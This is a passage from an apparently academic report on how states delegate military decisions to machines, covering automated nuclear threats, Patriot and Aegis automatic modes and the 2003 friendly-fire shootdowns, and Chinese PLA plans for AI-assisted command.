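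### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

A state might also automate its nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away his steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A threat to attack another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A computer programmed to launch would do so despite that risk, which could make the threat more believable.

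To test the idea, the researchers asked British respondents to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there. In one version, Putin orders the use of nuclear weapons himself. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

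Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat, said whether Britain should help defy it, and rated the risk of an accidental launch. Members of Parliament read both versions in random order, while each member of the public read only one. After the first survey, the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

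| Respondents | Expected chance of nuclear use | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No statistically significant change | Higher |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant change | About 9 points lower | No significant change |

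In the first survey, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed defying Putin when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when he kept control. Automation made some people more cautious, but between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying him, depending on the version.

The politicians put the chance of nuclear use at roughly 39 per cent in both versions of the scenario but were more willing to back down when a computer was involved, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the computer may have made them less certain of their estimate, or made it easier to explain to voters why they backed down. The sample included only 117 politicians, so the result needs to be replicated.

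These experiments measure what a threatening state might gain. Russia made the threat in every version, so they can't show whether an autocracy would be more tempted to automate than a democracy, or whether people would believe its threat more readily. In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on. A real government would struggle to prove this, and a secret system adds nothing to a threat. Soviet leaders rejected the plan to announce an automatic mode and never tried to explain the principles of their launch procedures to the United States.

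### Pledges of human control

In a joint 2022 paper, Britain, France and the United States promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the joint paper does not mention AI. The United States also promised to keep a human "in the loop" in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In its defence AI strategy of the same year, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI.

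In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Shanahan, a retired American general who once headed the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomes the agreement but stresses that it is not binding. He adds that the State Department removed a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the final version of its declaration on military AI. In March 2025, the head of US Strategic Command told senators that AI would speed up decisions but remain subordinate to human authority.

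The American wording leaves a lot open to interpretation. Depp and Scharre ask whether actions "critical to informing" a president include only those of the people immediately around him or also those of analysts much further down. An officer might just read out an algorithm's recommendation to attack, which would keep a person in the loop without adding human judgment. Depp and Scharre favour a law because a later administration could drop a policy. In April 2023, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to deny funding to any system that launches nuclear weapons without "meaningful human control".

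Russia had made no comparable pledge by January 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. In its published doctrine, Russia has since 2020 reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. In 2024 it extended this to massive launches of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as permitting a launch based only on early-warning data, but thinks Moscow may mainly want to keep an attacker guessing. He expects the basic Soviet procedures remain in place.

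In spring 2026, Horowitz listed China, France, Britain and the United States as the states that had made commitments on AI and nuclear decisions. The list does not follow regime type, since it includes China as well as three democracies. It does not clearly support the second-strike explanation either. Horowitz expects less secure states to be more reluctant to make such commitments, but China has made one and Russia, with a much larger arsenal, is not on the list. Outsiders can't verify these commitments, so they are weak evidence of how any of the four states would behave in a crisis.

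Russia might be able to pledge narrowly to keep a person in the launch decision without dismantling Perimeter, if an officer in the bunker still decides whether to launch. Perimeter would be harder to reconcile with the broader wording of the 2022 paper, because the officer's authority depends on sensors and a communications check to establish that Moscow's leaders are gone.

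## Automatic air defence in the United States, Iraq and North Vietnam

Air-defence crews have used automatic modes in combat, so their record can show how people and machines share a decision under fire, which Perimeter's can't because it has never had to order a launch. Air defence also allows a fairer comparison between regimes, because a crew has the same few seconds to respond to a missile heading for its ship under any government.

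### What SAGE left to officers

In the 1950s the US Air Force began building the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network for defending North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to regional direction centres, the first of which opened in 1958. A computer in each centre combined the readings into aircraft tracks, displayed them and calculated where a fighter could intercept each bomber. It could radio steering commands to the autopilots of some fighters, and it guided a long-range missile called Bomarc most of the way to its target.

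Officers decided what each track was and what to do about it. They compared unexplained tracks with filed flight plans, and a weapons director chose which fighter or missile to send. If the director chose a fighter, its pilot fired the weapons.

Soviet lecturers divided the work much the same way in 1968. The two governments had very different politics, but both expected bomber attacks, and a bomber took long enough to cross the Arctic for officers to study it.

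Later weapons left much less time to respond. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) links the decline of human control in air defence to supersonic aircraft and better missiles. Navies became especially worried after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-supplied missiles in 1967. The United States then developed Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship in the last seconds before a missile hits. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, will hit the ship and is travelling at a speed within set limits. The crew can adjust those limits by hand, according to SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017).

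### The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, entered service in 1983. An operator must approve each launch in one mode, while in the other the system automatically fires at anything that meets its criteria and the operator can only stop it. Officers can also write rules in advance that treat different kinds of target differently. SIPRI reports that the navy reserves the fully automatic mode for defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

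Keeping people in charge of the other shots has not prevented disasters. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. The crew, under stress and already expecting an attack, took it for a combat aircraft descending towards them.

The US Army's Patriot missile system offers the same two options, called semi-automatic and automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when leaders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly and civilian aircraft also fly, and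 its automatic mode gives the crew few chances to influence a decision before the missile launches.

When the US Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because the steps in shooting down a ballistic missile were too fast and complicated for people to take part in each one. Crews reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but the army ended the war confident in the system. It then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect. Patriot's history after 1991 fits the first half of a general pattern Horowitz describes, in which people expect too much of a new technology at first and stop looking for its errors, then may trust it too little after it has improved.

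### The shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units attacked nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, which made it appear to threaten the battery. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide.

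Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any further shots. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley explains how this precaution led to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare for a shot.
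3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18.

The commanders thought they had restored human approval for each shot. But in practice, the order to get ready had become an order to fire, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

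Training had not prepared Patriot crews to question the computer. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army acknowledged that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the sky. According to Hawley, Patriot's culture emphasized "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The army's investigators criticized the training for relying on "rote drills".

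A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found other faults. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes even to their own battalion. The task force thought that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but the war in Iraq involved only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

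These figures show how a rare error can matter a great deal. If *N* is the number of friendly flights, *e* the chance that a flight leads to a mistaken shot, and *M* the number of real missiles attacked, then:

*share of shots that are mistaken = eN ÷ (eN + M)*

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights make *e* about 1 in 20,000. With nine real missiles, the mistaken share is 2 ÷ 11, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the other figures had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. The calculation is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several, but it shows why the same automatic mode, with the same software and crew, can make sense in one war and be reckless in another.

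*Machine Failing* (2024), which covers both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot cases, puts more weight on how the military buys and develops its software. Hawley's evidence partly supports this. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its developers did not fully fix the problem and crews did not learn about it in training. Operators who don't know what mistakes to expect have little basis for overruling a computer in ten seconds.

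### What changed after 2003

The US Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. The air force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

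The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The army added further checks on firing decisions and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. It also tested a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters, since investigators no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an air battle. But Hawley reports that crews still shot at friendly aircraft in the 2006 trials, and that the army mostly ignored the crews' difficulties in its request to release the new software. Ten years later, he found that training was not much longer and that operators still changed jobs before they became truly proficient.

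This gives only limited support to the idea that democracies limit delegation. Investigators criticized the army, and the Defense Science Board published a summary of its findings. But the first and strictest limit came from another armed service, which was protecting its own pilots, and an autocracy's air force might well have done the same. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley says it never clearly defined the phrase, and in practice a person sitting at the console could meet the requirement.

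Patriot crews worked under tight control, practised fixed routines and delegated a great deal to the machine. This fits the prediction that tightly controlled units will automate more than units that practise mission command. Speed could also explain it, because Patriot crews may have to decide within ten seconds and infantry rarely do. The air force's order complicates the prediction, since it tightened control from above and reduced automatic firing.

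### KARI and the loss of the centre

Iraq bought its air-defence network, KARI, from France in the years before the 1991 war. A national centre in Baghdad supervised regional sector centres, which directed smaller intercept centres, missile batteries and fighters. Computers passed radar tracks up through the network and orders back down. KARI mainly helped headquarters make decisions. People still assigned the targets and fired the missiles.

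Central control of air defence suited Saddam Hussein, who had organized his forces to prevent coups and had reason to supervise armed aircraft and missile batteries closely. But Iraq also had ordinary military reasons to buy an automated air defence network. It fought Iran for most of the 1980s, and Israeli aircraft had destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in 1981. The purchase is therefore poor evidence that Saddam automated because he feared his officers.

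KARI's designers had prepared for raids by a few dozen aircraft. On the first night of the 1991 air campaign, the American-led coalition sent hundreds, along with cruise missiles and decoys. Stealth aircraft bombed the command centres while other forces attacked radars and communications.

Many Iraqi batteries then had to find targets with their own radars, which exposed them to anti-radiation missiles. The decoys encouraged them to turn the radars on early. Surviving crews learned to keep their radars off, and many fired missiles without radar guidance, which rarely hit anything. Iraq still had many missiles and guns, and low-flying aircraft remained at risk, but the batteries no longer fought as one system. The coalition lost 38 aircraft in combat in about six weeks.

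An automatic firing mode would not have solved the batteries' main problem, because software needs radar data as much as a crew does. Independent crews might have done better if they had practised switching their radars on only briefly, moving often and sharing information with neighbouring batteries. Rulers who fear coups tend to discourage this kind of training and communication.

The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and losing contact is dangerous in other armies too. In January 2020 an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. An Iranian general said the operator had been unable to reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran is an autocracy and its operator made the decision himself, but his situation was much like that of the American crew that shot down the Tornado.

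### Two authoritarian air defences

In *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World*, Biddle and Zirkle (1996) compared Iraq's air defence with North Vietnam's. Iraq had the more advanced network, but North Vietnam got more out of its equipment. Both governments were authoritarian, but Saddam Hussein distrusted his officers, while North Vietnam's Communist leaders had a fairly secure relationship with theirs. Biddle and Zirkle argued that conflict between rulers and officers prevents a country from making good use of sophisticated weapons.

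North Vietnam's main anti-aircraft missile was the Soviet S-75, which entered service in 1957. Its crews adapted to changing American tactics by moving between prepared sites, hiding their launchers and switching on their radars only briefly. In December 1972 American B-52 bombers jammed those radars heavily, but the crews found ways to aim through the jamming and shot down 15 of the bombers.

North Vietnam achieved this with ground controllers closely directing its fighter pilots, in the Soviet manner, so centralized command alone can't explain why Iraq's defences collapsed. Trust between leaders and officers may have made the difference, because it allowed the realistic training and merit-based promotion that Talmadge found in North Vietnam. RAND researchers have also argued that inflexible command and poor training often keep new equipment from improving an army's performance in developing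 countries.

There are several other possible explanations for the two countries' records:

- **Time.** North Vietnam had years to learn, with pauses in the bombing. Iraq's network lost many of its main centres within days.
- **The attacker's weapons.** The coalition had stealth aircraft and much better precision weapons than the Americans had in the 1960s.
- **Restraint.** Washington kept some areas off limits in North Vietnam and at first did not let pilots attack missile sites under construction.
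- **Foreign help.** Soviet instructors trained North Vietnamese crews and fired some of the first missiles themselves. Iraq was largely isolated by 1991.

The United States lost more than 900 aircraft over North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, but these differences make it misleading to compare that number with Iraq's 38. The evidence of how crews adapted is more useful, and it suggests that distrust can matter more than regime type for how well a force fights with complex equipment.

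The comparison provides much less evidence about willingness to delegate, because the Soviet-made missiles that both countries mainly used had no equivalent of Patriot's automatic mode. Their crews could not choose between approving each shot and letting the machine fire. The comparison also can't show whether mission command or centralized command makes crews more willing to use such a mode. It fits Talmadge's view that rulers who fear coups discourage technical expertise. That view is a problem for Horowitz's argument that distrustful autocrats will turn to machines.

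### Who owns automatic defences

Estimates of how many countries have automatic defences vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Michael Horowitz, who helped oversee American policy on autonomous weapons, gave the most recent figure in a 2026 interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Countries with defences that can fire automatically under supervision | At least 30 |
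| SIPRI, 2017 | Countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences | At least 89 |
| Bode and Watts, 2021 | States that have operated any of 28 selected air-defence systems | At least 60 |
| Horowitz's interview with Schneider, 2026 | Militaries that have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s | About 40 |

SIPRI's count is the broadest, but it includes the S-75, which needs a human to decide to fire. A better estimate is that 30 to 40 militaries have defences that can fire without a human decision.

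Democracies and autocracies both own automatic air defences. Scharre and Horowitz list Germany, Japan and Spain among Patriot's operators, as well as Egypt, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Australia, Canada, Bahrain and Egypt all use Phalanx to protect their ships. Russia, China and India use Kashtan, a Russian weapon with a similar purpose. A country's supplier seems to be a better predictor of which system it owns than its form of government.

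This pattern does not fit a simple theory that autocracies delegate more than democracies, or the reverse. Regime type could still affect who may switch on the automatic mode and how often, but little public information exists about that, and even official statements can be hard to interpret. In 2014 a British minister told parliament that a person must authorize the release of every weapon, including Phalanx, but Bode and Watts also cite British doctrine that describes Phalanx's automatic mode. The minister may have meant that someone approves each burst of fire, or only that someone turns the gun on.

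Weapons that protect tanks from incoming missiles provide a stronger test, because they must react in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time for human approval. SIPRI found that all 17 models it studied could carry out the whole process without a human. By 2017 Israel and Russia had both used them in combat. The United States had pioneered the technology but had not yet fielded it, partly because the explosions could hurt civilians and friendly troops nearby. Israel, a democracy, therefore made the same choice as autocratic Russia and a different one from the democratic United States.

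The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, comes closest to the ideal comparison, which would be between forces that have the same automatic mode but different orders. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to find, warn and shoot people without human help. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and approve the shot. DODAAM reportedly sold the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both autocracies, to guard air bases and other sites. According to the company, every user chose the mode that requires human approval. The company had an interest in making its product sound safe, and SIPRI did not verify the settings. But if the claim is true, two autocracies could have let a machine decide whether to shoot people and chose not to. A guard also has much more time to decide about a person walking towards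 a fence than an air defence crew has to decide about an incoming missile.

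## China's plans for AI in a centralized, Party-controlled military

Unlike Iraq, which bought its air-defence network abroad, China has a strong AI industry of its own. This makes its plans better evidence of what the rulers of a centralized army want from machines when they have a choice. Chinese officers and engineers publish a great deal about those plans but much less about what their units use.

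### Commanders, commissars and the "five incapables"

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and its first duty is to keep the Party in power. Xi Jinping leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Above company level, a commander and a political commissar share command of each unit as equals. In *The PLA and Mission Command*, Wortzel (2024) argues that the commissar tends to dominate, because he controls promotions and awards and keeps the files on everyone's political reliability, including the commander's.

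The Soviet army also had commissars, at first to watch officers who had served the tsar. By the end of the Second World War they worked mainly on propaganda and morale, so Soviet writers could insist that one person is responsible for each decision. China's commissars kept their share of command, and a Chinese commander has to make decisions jointly with one who can end his career.

Chinese leaders doubt their officers' competence as well as their loyalty. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces and handle the unexpected (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026, *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*). Mission command requires nearly the same five abilities. A Pentagon report, as summarized by DT Next, also lists commander proficiency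 among the PLA's significant deficiencies.

Leaders also suspect that units lie to them. Lim (2026) reports in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that new disciplinary rules from late 2025 forbid units to fake their readiness for war or invent training results. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. They were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August the seven-seat commission had only two members left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who had spent his career enforcing Party discipline. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key posts had permanent holders.

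### From command automation to intelligentization

The PLA began automating command half a century before these purges. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces the work to 1973, when Premier Zhou Enlai decided to set up a pilot project in the missile force. The Central Military Commission extended it to the other forces in 1978. The early systems, much like those in the Soviet Union, could not easily share data between services. The General Staff introduced a common command platform in the 2000s. In 2016 the commission opened a joint operations command centre and created regional theatre commands that are supposed to work the same way in peace and war.

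Kania finds that the PLA centralizes command at the strategic level and for joint operations, but also wants commanders to use their own initiative when a battle becomes confused. Her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, argues that Chinese leaders loosen or tighten control depending on the type of operation and what they stand to gain or lose. It disputes the common expectation that Party control will keep the PLA from innovating. Much of her evidence comes from military textbooks, journals and official media, so it is stronger on what the PLA teaches than on how officers behave when working alongside political commissars.

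Intelligentization is the Chinese military's term for rebuilding its forces and command around AI. It is the last of three overlapping stages: mechanization provides modern weapons, informatization connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi called for faster progress on intelligentization in 2017, and he wants a world-class military by the middle of the century. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, has called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. But Bresnick notes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that the Chinese military had released no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Most of the material available to outsiders is proposals by individual officers and researchers.

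### What Chinese authors want AI to do

Wang and colleagues, writing for RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal and news articles from January 2024 to July 2025, though they read only the abstracts of some. Most of the research concerned the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Gao and Chen, two officers of an air-defence brigade, made one of the boldest proposals. Headquarters would issue a list of targets in real time rather than choose weapons for them in advance. Software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and complete the kill chain "autonomously", much as a ride-hailing app sends a suitable driver. People might still choose the targets, but the officers do not make clear whether anyone would approve each strike.

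The public evidence of use varies a great deal by task:

| Task | Published aim | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies | Fully automated warehouses, and deliveries that adjust to needs in battle | Army, navy and air force units report using AI to manage warehouses |
| Training | AI-assisted teaching and simulated battles | Numerous news reports from military units and schools |
| Drone swarms | Drones that divide up targets and coordinate attacks themselves | State television showed a university test in which one person controlled more than 200 drones |
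| Faster command decisions | Software that assigns weapons and shortens the time from detection to attack | Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussions |

The PLA seems to have gone furthest in using AI to manage supplies, where data are plentiful and success is easy to define. This fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's account of where machines do well. But secrecy could also explain the pattern, because Chinese media rarely cover weapons in as much detail as warehouses.

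Researchers are building headquarters assistants based on large language models. *艾武大模型+*, by Cui, Gao and colleagues, presents "Aiwu Large Model+", developed at a university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. Defense One (2025) describes it as a virtual assistant that plans tasks inside command systems. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, by Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), includes sample answers from a model for command and control. When asked how a commander reaches a decision, the model lists analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up a plan. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a planning system around DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, and found that it planned battlefield tasks and followed instructions well in their experiments.

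These systems support human decisions. Researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College went further, but only in a laboratory. They built a virtual commander with supreme authority over all the services in computer war games. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, Chen reports that it imitates a human commander's experience, habits of thought and even flaws, and that China forbids AI to lead its real forces.

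PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next development but a distant one, according to NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Research priorities in 2026 suggest that much of the work is unfinished. In September, the big data and decision-making laboratory (大数据与决策国家级重点实验室) at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) published its annual call for proposals, *2026 年度开放基金指南* (2026). The topics included how several AI agents could work together to draft plans and reach trustworthy decisions.

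### The debate over weak commanders

American analysts have argued more openly than Chinese officers that AI could make up for weak commanders. Lim discusses a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Bresnick and two colleagues, who drew on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They suggested that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Wang and colleagues also list this as a use to watch for, though they did not find evidence of it.

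Some Chinese research addresses officers' weaknesses more modestly. Engineers are working on software that adapts its recommendations to the user's field and to how uncertain the situation is. Others want to use AI simulations to train officers who have never fought a war. This training would aim to help officers make better decisions themselves. The simulations would also produce data for an eventual "command brain".

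China's official position is that people, not AI, make military decisions. Lim searched about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's newspaper. The number that explicitly gave the human commander the final decision or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles on AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them containing such a statement rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. The newspaper has repeated the principle consistently, but most of the increase reflects its growing coverage of AI.

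The usual justification is that a machine can't bear responsibility for war. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College concludes from this that officers must learn to ask an AI model good questions, understand its limits and establish in advance who is accountable. In Lim's sample, arguments about operations outnumber arguments about Party control by more than 20 to 1. Lim warns against reading too much into the ratio, since officers who defend the commander's authority are also defending their own standing. Articles in an official newspaper also don't show what officers privately believe.

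The principle that the commander decides would also allow extensive centralization, because it doesn't specify which commander. A general could satisfy it by approving an AI-generated plan for every battalion in his theatre, even if the battalion commanders had nothing to decide.

### Doubts about data and trust

Other Chinese authors question whether the technology is good enough. Bresnick, at the Georgetown University research centre CSET, read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16. Authors across the 59 articles worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, weak testing standards, cyberattacks and losing communications in a major war. Many thought the PLA was still behind the United States. Some feared that untrustworthy AI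 could kill civilians, attack friendly forces, or start or escalate a war.

Later articles in Wang and colleagues' review contain many of the same technical complaints. The writers also describe "information cocoons", in which an officer sees only what the software selects. Others worry about AI models inventing false statements, and about errors so unlike human ones that officers would not think to look for them. Two writers expect AI to change the fog of war without removing it. These concerns resemble Western ones about automation bias, and they fit poorly with the idea that Chinese officers are eager to let machines decide.

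However, Wang and colleagues found little about escalation. Their sample leaned towards technical journals, which may explain the difference from Bresnick's findings. Chinese researchers may also keep sensitive discussion to internal publications, or have become more careful about what they publish. Bresnick warned that tighter censorship could distort this kind of evidence.

Lim argues that purges could corrupt the data that military AI needs. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to report what the leader wants to hear, and software that estimates readiness from their reports would learn from the false figures. Of the newspaper articles Lim studied, about 340 link AI to data quality and others discuss fabricated reports, but none connects the purges to the quality of data for military AI. Their Chinese authors may not have noticed the connection, or may not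 be free to write about it.

The effect of distrust would vary by task. Exaggerated readiness reports would hardly affect a program that recognizes ships in satellite images, because it depends mainly on sensors. They could mislead a program that relies heavily on them to advise whether a brigade is ready to attack. Distrust may therefore do the most damage to the systems meant to compensate for weak commanders.

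### Mission command with commissars

Some Chinese officers want to deal with weak commanders by giving them more responsibility. In 2022, four mid-ranking officers published an article on mission command in *China Military Science*, the PLA's leading doctrinal journal. According to Wortzel, they traced the idea through American field manuals from 1905 onwards and implied that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt it. They quoted Mao, Xi, and Engels's view that people, not weapons, win wars. Wortzel thinks they used the quotations to protect themselves from the charge of admiring a Western method.

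Training has changed a little. In a 2018 exercise, trainee sergeants carried out all the functions of a missile firing unit, whereas earlier trainees had only followed an instructor's orders at their own posts. The *PLA Daily* called it a "baby step". But a PLA manual on joint mobile ground operations tells commanders to be flexible without mentioning mission command. Wortzel thinks the Party system is probably too rigid for mission command. He expects everyone from senior leaders to sergeants to depend increasingly on central orders and automated decision-making, which an enemy could disrupt or hack.

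In their October 2025 study for RAND, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues found more momentum. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that there was "ample evidence" of Chinese strategists calling for mission command, and that some units were experimenting with it in exercises. It has appeared in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters, where headquarters would find close supervision hard anyway. He did not know how widely it had spread. The study considers three possible futures:

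| Future | How command would change | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | Beijing trusts officers with much more authority | Faster and more resilient decisions, which might embolden leaders to use force |
| Partial adoption | Senior leaders support the idea, but mid-level commanders distrust their subordinates | Uneven performance, with some units exceeding their authority in a crisis |
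| Continued centralization | Party control remains the priority | Slower, less flexible decisions and perhaps a weaker will to fight |

In "skip-echelon" command, a senior leader bypasses the headquarters in between and gives orders to a lower unit. RAND's summary links it to partial adoption, because generals may step in where the middle ranks hold the reform back. Defense News links it to continued centralization. Skip-echelon command could occur in either case, and AI that condenses reports from distant battalions would make it easier.

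Dual command also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose, for illustration, that a staff needs 40 minutes to prepare a plan and the commander and commissar then confer for 20. If AI cuts the staff's work to 10 minutes, the total falls from 60 minutes to 30, of which the conference takes 20. The Party could accept that delay, approve certain responses in advance, or let one of the two leaders decide alone in an emergency. Approving responses in advance would preserve central control best and resembles the Soviet idea of "algorithmic control". Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect friction between the two lines of command to slow decisions even if Beijing fully embraces mission command.

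### The staff agent for battalions

In spring 2026 several news sites reported that a Chinese AI system had outperformed experienced commanders. The reports go back to a paper by a team under Bo Huang of NUDT, published on 12 March in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent that supports a battalion commander much as an experienced staff officer would:

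1. It receives fragmentary reports from the battlefield, and a large language model combines them into an account of what is happening.
2. It keeps important facts in a memory that it can use when jamming interrupts new reports.
3. It ranks the information and filters out what seems unimportant.
4. It points out the main dangers and what the commander still needs to find out.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated amphibious landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service and research experience in amphibious warfare. According to CW Pakistan, the agent helped the command team act 43 per cent faster than before. It also recalled vital information with more than 90 per cent accuracy under jamming, which the experts could not match.

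The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*, reports the first result differently, saying the AI made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders. That is a very different claim from the AI helping a team work faster, which fits the agent's design better. The figure is also ambiguous, because a ten-minute decision would take 5.7 minutes if the time fell by 43 per cent but about 7 if the speed rose by 43 per cent. Neither result shows whether the decisions were any good, and five experts are a small group to test against.

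The news reports also differ on whether the PLA uses the agent. CW Pakistan describes it as deployed and as part of a command platform that can support battalion-level operations, while The Defense Post describes a test in simulated assaults. *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, reposted by 1001rss, also opens with a simulated assault, though its headline reports a deployment. Researchers can install software on a command platform long before any battalion receives it, so these accounts establish a prototype and a simulated trial but not routine use.

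Another reason for caution is that an earlier *South China Morning Post* story about a paper in the same journal caused trouble for the technology company Baidu by linking its chatbot to a military AI. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* showed that the military AI did not exist. The researchers had only proposed a framework for a "situation awareness agent" and tested Baidu's model by asking it a question. Huang's team appears to have gone further, because its paper reports a working agent and measured results.

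The idea of having software tell a commander what he needs to know is older than large language models. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *基于知识图谱的指挥员关键信息需求生成方法*, also from NUDT, proposed generating a commander's critical information requirements from a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts and the connections between them. American doctrine defines these requirements as information "the commander identifies as being critical" to a timely decision. Many American commanders regard choosing them as their own job, according to NDU Press (2024). An agent that proposes them therefore takes over a step the commander would otherwise take, even if he makes every later decision himself. It might help an inexperienced officer who does not know what to ask, but it could also keep him from learning or leave him unaware of something the agent omitted.

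### Does distrust explain the turn to AI?

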